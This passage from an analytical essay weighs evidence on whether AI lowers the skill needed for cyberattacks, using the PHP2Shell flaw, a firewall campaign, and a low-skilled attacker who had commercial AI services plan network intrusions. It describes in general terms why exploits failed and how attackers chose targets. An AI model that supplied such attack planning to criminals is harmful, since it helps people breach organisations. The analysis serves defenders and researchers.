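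The reader has a point about scams, which have clearly grown a great deal, whatever the reason. But the figures barely help us judge Saxe's claim about exploits, because fraud accounts for nearly 85% of the losses. Cryptocurrency investment scams alone cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to talk to the victims. Chatbots could plausibly make a big difference to these scams, because they take so many hours of conversation, but none of that work requires an exploit.

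Ransomware losses reported to the FBI were only $32 million, and the 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI reported no losses. These figures are weak evidence of how much AI helps ransomware gangs, because the FBI's total excludes lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no amount.

### People who are not yet attackers

Saxe and Hutchins mostly discuss people who already commit cybercrime. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), Schneier was more concerned with people who might start. He recalled that in 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a Senate committee they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Such damage took skill then, but ready-made tools later increased the number of potential attackers by letting "script kiddies" launch attacks without that skill. Schneier thinks AI is increasing the number much faster,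 although skilled attackers still get better results from the same models. He also worries that the newcomers will have fewer scruples, because they won't have had the kind of long training that usually instils a code of ethics in doctors and engineers.

A reader of Schneier's essay replied that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. That is roughly true when they all run the same tool against a well-defended network. It doesn't apply to organisations with known weaknesses, such as the NHS bodies that had not patched Windows in 2017. It is also less true of AI agents, which can try something else when the first method fails.

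James Lewis makes a prediction similar to Schneier's in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He thinks that the leading cyber powers have had abilities like those of Mythos for years, at a higher cost, and that the best criminal groups are already good enough to succeed. He expects the main beneficiaries to be states without dedicated hacking units and criminals without resources, and he predicts a surge in crime but not an existential threat. He also expects rising profits to attract more investment and cause a temporary shortage of "cybercrime talent". So even in his forecast, a lack of skilled people could be what limits attackers once exploits are cheap.

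Neither Schneier nor Lewis offers data on how many people would attack if they could. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, does describe an individual case. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The case fits both Schneier's argument, because the attacker had little skill, and Saxe's, because stolen passwords were enough for the attack.

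Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "skill". Saxe mainly means the skill to make exploits, which most criminals can do without. Hutchins adds that they can buy what more skilled people make. Smeets and Joyce emphasise the skill to run an operation, which even states struggle to develop. Schneier means both, because the models he describes can break in and then steal data or deploy ransomware. These views are largely compatible, since an established gang may gain little from free exploits while a beginner gains a lot from a system that handles the whole attack.

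How many people a lack of skill keeps out is still disputed, and studying today's attackers can't settle it, because they are the people it didn't keep out. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out attacks and only 100 can. An investigator might study all 100 and correctly find that none of them lacks exploits. If a new tool then enabled one in ten of the other 900 to attack, the number of attackers would rise from 100 to 190. If the 900 also lacked servers or a way to collect money, the number might hardly rise. The investigator's findings about the original 100 would be the same in both cases.

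Experts' knowledge of past cases is still useful for establishing that attackers have succeeded without a particular input, and roughly how often they did so in the cases the expert saw. It is a poor guide to what will happen when that input becomes far easier to obtain, and it leaves out attacks that nobody detected or attempted. Secrecy is another problem. Smeets, who has never held a security clearance, says his view is limited, but even insiders disagree. He notes that Ash Carter, a former US defense secretary, thought American cyber operations against Islamic State were often not very effective, while some generals considered them highly effective.

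## What AI has added so far

### PHP2Shell, a flaw without a reliable exploit

PHP2Shell is the nickname of two decade-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers found them with the help of AI models, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. In October 2026, attackers learned of the flaws about a day before PHP's developers released a patch, but they did not get an exploit that worked reliably. This was nearly the reverse of the EternalBlue leak in 2017, which gave attackers a finished exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

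The details leaked on 20 October along with a proof of concept, which is code that shows a flaw is real but may fail against systems as they are normally set up. On 22 October, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 41 million exposed PHP services on affected versions and only about one million on a fixed one (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*).

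Attackers also had plenty of machines to attack from. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company's sensors blocked attack attempts from 1,187 internet addresses between 21 and 25 October. On 22 October, 405 addresses joined in within five hours, and 72% of them had recently attacked React2Shell, an earlier flaw in widely used web software. CrowdSec concluded that a known group of machines had switched targets in one morning.

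Yet on 26 October CrowdSec still knew of no publicly confirmed compromise. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts and two successes by 28 October. Both successes came from the same address and were against vulnerable machines that GreyNoise was running as sensors. That is about one success per 100,000 attempts, which is a poor guide to how often a good exploit would work, because much of the code in circulation could never have worked. Half of the addresses CrowdSec saw also sent only one request, although the known methods need several.

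Security firms withdrew some early reports of real break-ins. Sophos retracted one within days, and Palo Alto Networks withdrew another, about a European government agency, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but he had deliberately set them up to make the attack easy.

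Mass attacks do not seem to have followed in November or December. Tsai (2026) collected reports in *PHP2Shell* until 13 November, and none describes a mass attack. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same attack path, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Spies could have entered many sites unnoticed, but a worm like WannaCry would have been hard to miss in software that runs most websites.

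### Why the published code failed

One obstacle was a standard protection that shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, so an attacker can't predict where they are. Spencer McIntyre of the security firm VulnCheck told Greig that the published code worked only in researchers' own environments or on servers with unusual settings. His team got around the protection, but he said this was "far from trivial".

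Ordinary web traffic was another obstacle, because the attack needs several requests in a row to reach the same running copy of PHP. A web server divides incoming requests among many copies, and on a busy site other visitors' requests get in between. The attacker also has to know exactly which build of PHP the server runs.

In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer who says he is not an exploit specialist, made a rough estimate of how long an attack would take. An attacker who didn't know the setup might have to try 50 common versions against 1,000 possible numbers of copies, or 50,000 attempts. At ten seconds each, that is almost six days for one website, before any repeats. The owner would probably notice and start blocking the attacker.

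Experts got past these obstacles much faster than that suggests. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, was describing an unreleased exploit that worked on busy servers with normal settings. Wiz, another security company, said some of its partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against a variety of targets.

PHP2Shell is therefore good evidence that a lack of exploits can be what limits attackers. They had millions of targets and machines ready to use, and they clearly wanted to try, yet very little happened. Patching can't explain why so little happened in the first few days, because only about one in 40 of the services Censys counted had the fix. Saxe may still be right that most criminals don't need new exploits, but anyone who wanted to attack ordinary websites in bulk through these flaws did need one. How much harm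 they would have done with it is a separate question, as the DoublePulsar infections of 2017 suggest.

Models such as Claude Mythos could already write exploits, and the episode was also an unplanned test of how well AI does this. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr told SC Media UK that the entire industry was "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning companies were paying for AI models to work on it. After about a week, still no public exploit worked on a normal PHP setup, although several expert teams had private ones that did.

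So AI did not let just anyone turn these flaws into a reliable exploit within days. It may have helped the experts a lot, but they have not said how much of their exploits AI wrote. Some of the gap could also come from access to better models, or from experts choosing not to publish. Hutchins told Greig that nobody could predict how long attackers would take to build a viable exploit. He also warned that several groups probably had lists of vulnerable servers ready for when one appeared.

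### A team that did get in

CrowdSec's report of no known compromises was already out of date when it appeared. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported on 28 October that the Israeli security company Dream had uncovered a campaign by a suspected Chinese group. The group had combined PHP2Shell with a known Linux flaw to take full control of 25 servers, including three in a US government-affiliated network. It used its own exploit, built for one vendor's firewalls.

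| Step in the campaign | Devices left |
|---|---|
| Firewalls with a management page open to the internet | About 19,000 |
| Firewalls that answered with their version | About 5,000 |
| Suitable versions in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | 240 |
| Devices the group took over | 25 |

The group took over about 10% of the targets on its final list, a far better result than the mass scanners had. Much of this was probably due to its choice of target, a piece of tradecraft that avoided the problems that had defeated the public code. Firewalls on the same software release run the same version of PHP with similar settings, so the group could develop its exploit in a lab and expect it to work elsewhere. A firewall's management page also presumably gets much less traffic than a popular website.

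AI's part in the campaign is less certain. Dream found Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the attackers' infrastructure, along with an AI hacking platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. None of this establishes that AI wrote the exploit. The group evidently had skilled people, who went on to extract passwords and map the US network's users and computers. AI mainly saves such a team time, which matters once a patch is out. The group had a working exploit within five days of the leak, unless it learned of the flaws earlier. Someone knew of them by 17 October, when Amazon's sensors picked up an attempt to exploit them.

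### What AI gave a less skilled attacker

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker with far less ability. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker searched for login pages open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked where the owner required only a password. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls. This appears to be the low-skilled attacker in GAO's report.

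Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and a description of the network behind it. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts that extracted this information, plan the next steps and build tools for exploring the network. Amazon thought this much custom software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into more machines.

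The plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network didn't match them. According to the attacker's notes, attempts to exploit known flaws repeatedly failed because the victim had patched the software, closed the port or was running a different system. The attacker couldn't compile custom exploits or work out why one had failed, and moved on to easier victims. The AI-written tools also broke in unusual situations.

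Even so, the attacker copied the complete password databases of several organisations and targeted their backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack. Amazon does not report that any ransomware followed.

The attacker used AI for programming, planning and a lot of routine labour, and used no zero-days. This supports Saxe's view that criminals can manage without new exploits. It also supports Schneier's worry about newcomers, because AWS judged that an operation of this size would once have needed a bigger and more skilled team. But the case is limited evidence of uplift, because criminals have long used automatic tools to try weak passwords on exposed devices, and this attacker might have got into many of the same firewalls without AI. AI probably made a bigger difference afterwards, when the attacker had to make sense of hundreds of unfamiliar networks.

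### One operator and hundreds of victims

AI also helped sort through victims in an operation that did have a working exploit. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) traced this large hacking operation to a single operator. The operator's software searched the internet for systems with the React2Shell flaw, confirmed which ones it could exploit, collected passwords and other secrets, and scored the victims. It then reported each success to the operator through the messaging app Telegram. There were more than 900 successful exploits, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Telegram Bots to Track 900+ React2Shell Exploits*.

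The DFIR Report describes AI as a way to speed up collecting and sorting in an already mature operation. It found direct evidence of exploitation at some victims but could not confirm it at others, so the 900 successful exploits may have harmed fewer than 900 organisations.

The React2Shell operator and the mass scanners of October 2026 both had automatic tools and a long list of possible victims. The operator also had an exploit that worked, which was enough to move the bottleneck from breaking in to studying the break-ins, since one person can't study hundreds of them by hand. The invented gang in the first section likewise ran short of operators once it had plenty of exploits. AI that picks out the most valuable victims lets one operator do the work of several, but it would have been little use to the October scanners, who had almost no actual victims to sort.

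Investigators know so much about the FortiGate attacker and the React2Shell operator because both left their files on servers that outsiders could open. The known cases are therefore probably unrepresentative. Attackers who use AI more skilfully may also be better at hiding it, and those who tried AI and failed are unlikely to appear in reports.

### Techniques and costs

AI companies have another source of evidence, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic's June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts reportedly found about 16 attack techniques among the least skilled users and about 20 among the most skilled. This would fit the idea that AI lets beginners use methods they could not have managed alone.

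Counting techniques does not measure harm. Stealing a password from one home computer can count as the same technique as stealing every password in a hospital. The count may also include techniques that a user tried and failed to carry out. The FortiGate attacker would score high on this measure because the AI-written plans covered every phase of an attack, even though most of the harder steps failed. Data from banned accounts also leave out people Anthropic did not catch and anyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer.

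In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa, Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from more than 12,000 recorded cases of people using AI in cyberattacks. They drew up seven typical attack patterns and looked for the steps that require the most resources from attackers and that AI might make much less demanding. They then wrote 50 challenges to test models on different phases of an attack.

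Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 60 spent studying the victim's network and 5 spent writing malware. An AI system that writes the malware instantly saves 5 hours, while one that halves the time spent studying the network saves 30. A test that covered only malware writing would make the first system look more dangerous, although the second saves six times as much time.

This approach comes close to looking for the binding constraint and is more informative than a single score for hacking ability. Its results date quickly, though, because models from early 2025 are far behind those of late 2026. Solving a challenge is also easier in some ways than attacking a real organisation, where defenders may react and the attacker doesn't know in advance that a solution exists.

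Such challenges also don't measure uplift directly. That would take a trial in which similar groups of beginners tried the same tasks, some with AI and some with only the hacking tools and guides that anyone can already download. If 30% of the group with AI succeeded and 20% of the group without it did, the uplift would be 10 percentage points, however well the AI performed on its own. Amazon and The DFIR Report could not make that comparison because they saw only attackers who had AI.

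### Twice as many flaws

Changes in the total number of exploited flaws roughly show what is happening beyond individual cases. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported by the French technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

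AI could have made a difference to attackers even if the share of flaws exploited held steady at 1.4%, because the number exploited would still have roughly doubled. The 2025 total was below 50,000 flaws, and 1.4% of that is fewer than 700, while 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400. If AI had mostly found obscure flaws that nobody could use, the share would probably have fallen.

Twice as many exploited flaws does not mean twice as many victims, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one organisation or a million. For example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the two PHP2Shell flaws as exploited on 26 October, when there was still no sign of mass attacks. If attackers are short of operators, they may be spreading the same number of break-ins over more flaws. The figure for 2026 may still rise, because attackers often start exploiting flaws months after they become public.

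The larger number of flaws is a problem for defenders even if attackers never use most of them. An organisation can't know which 1.4% attackers will choose, so it has about twice as many flaws to check. Every delay in patching also gives attackers longer to turn a proof of concept into a working exploit. Junfeng Yang of Columbia University told Lake that AI was making old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence had not sped up.
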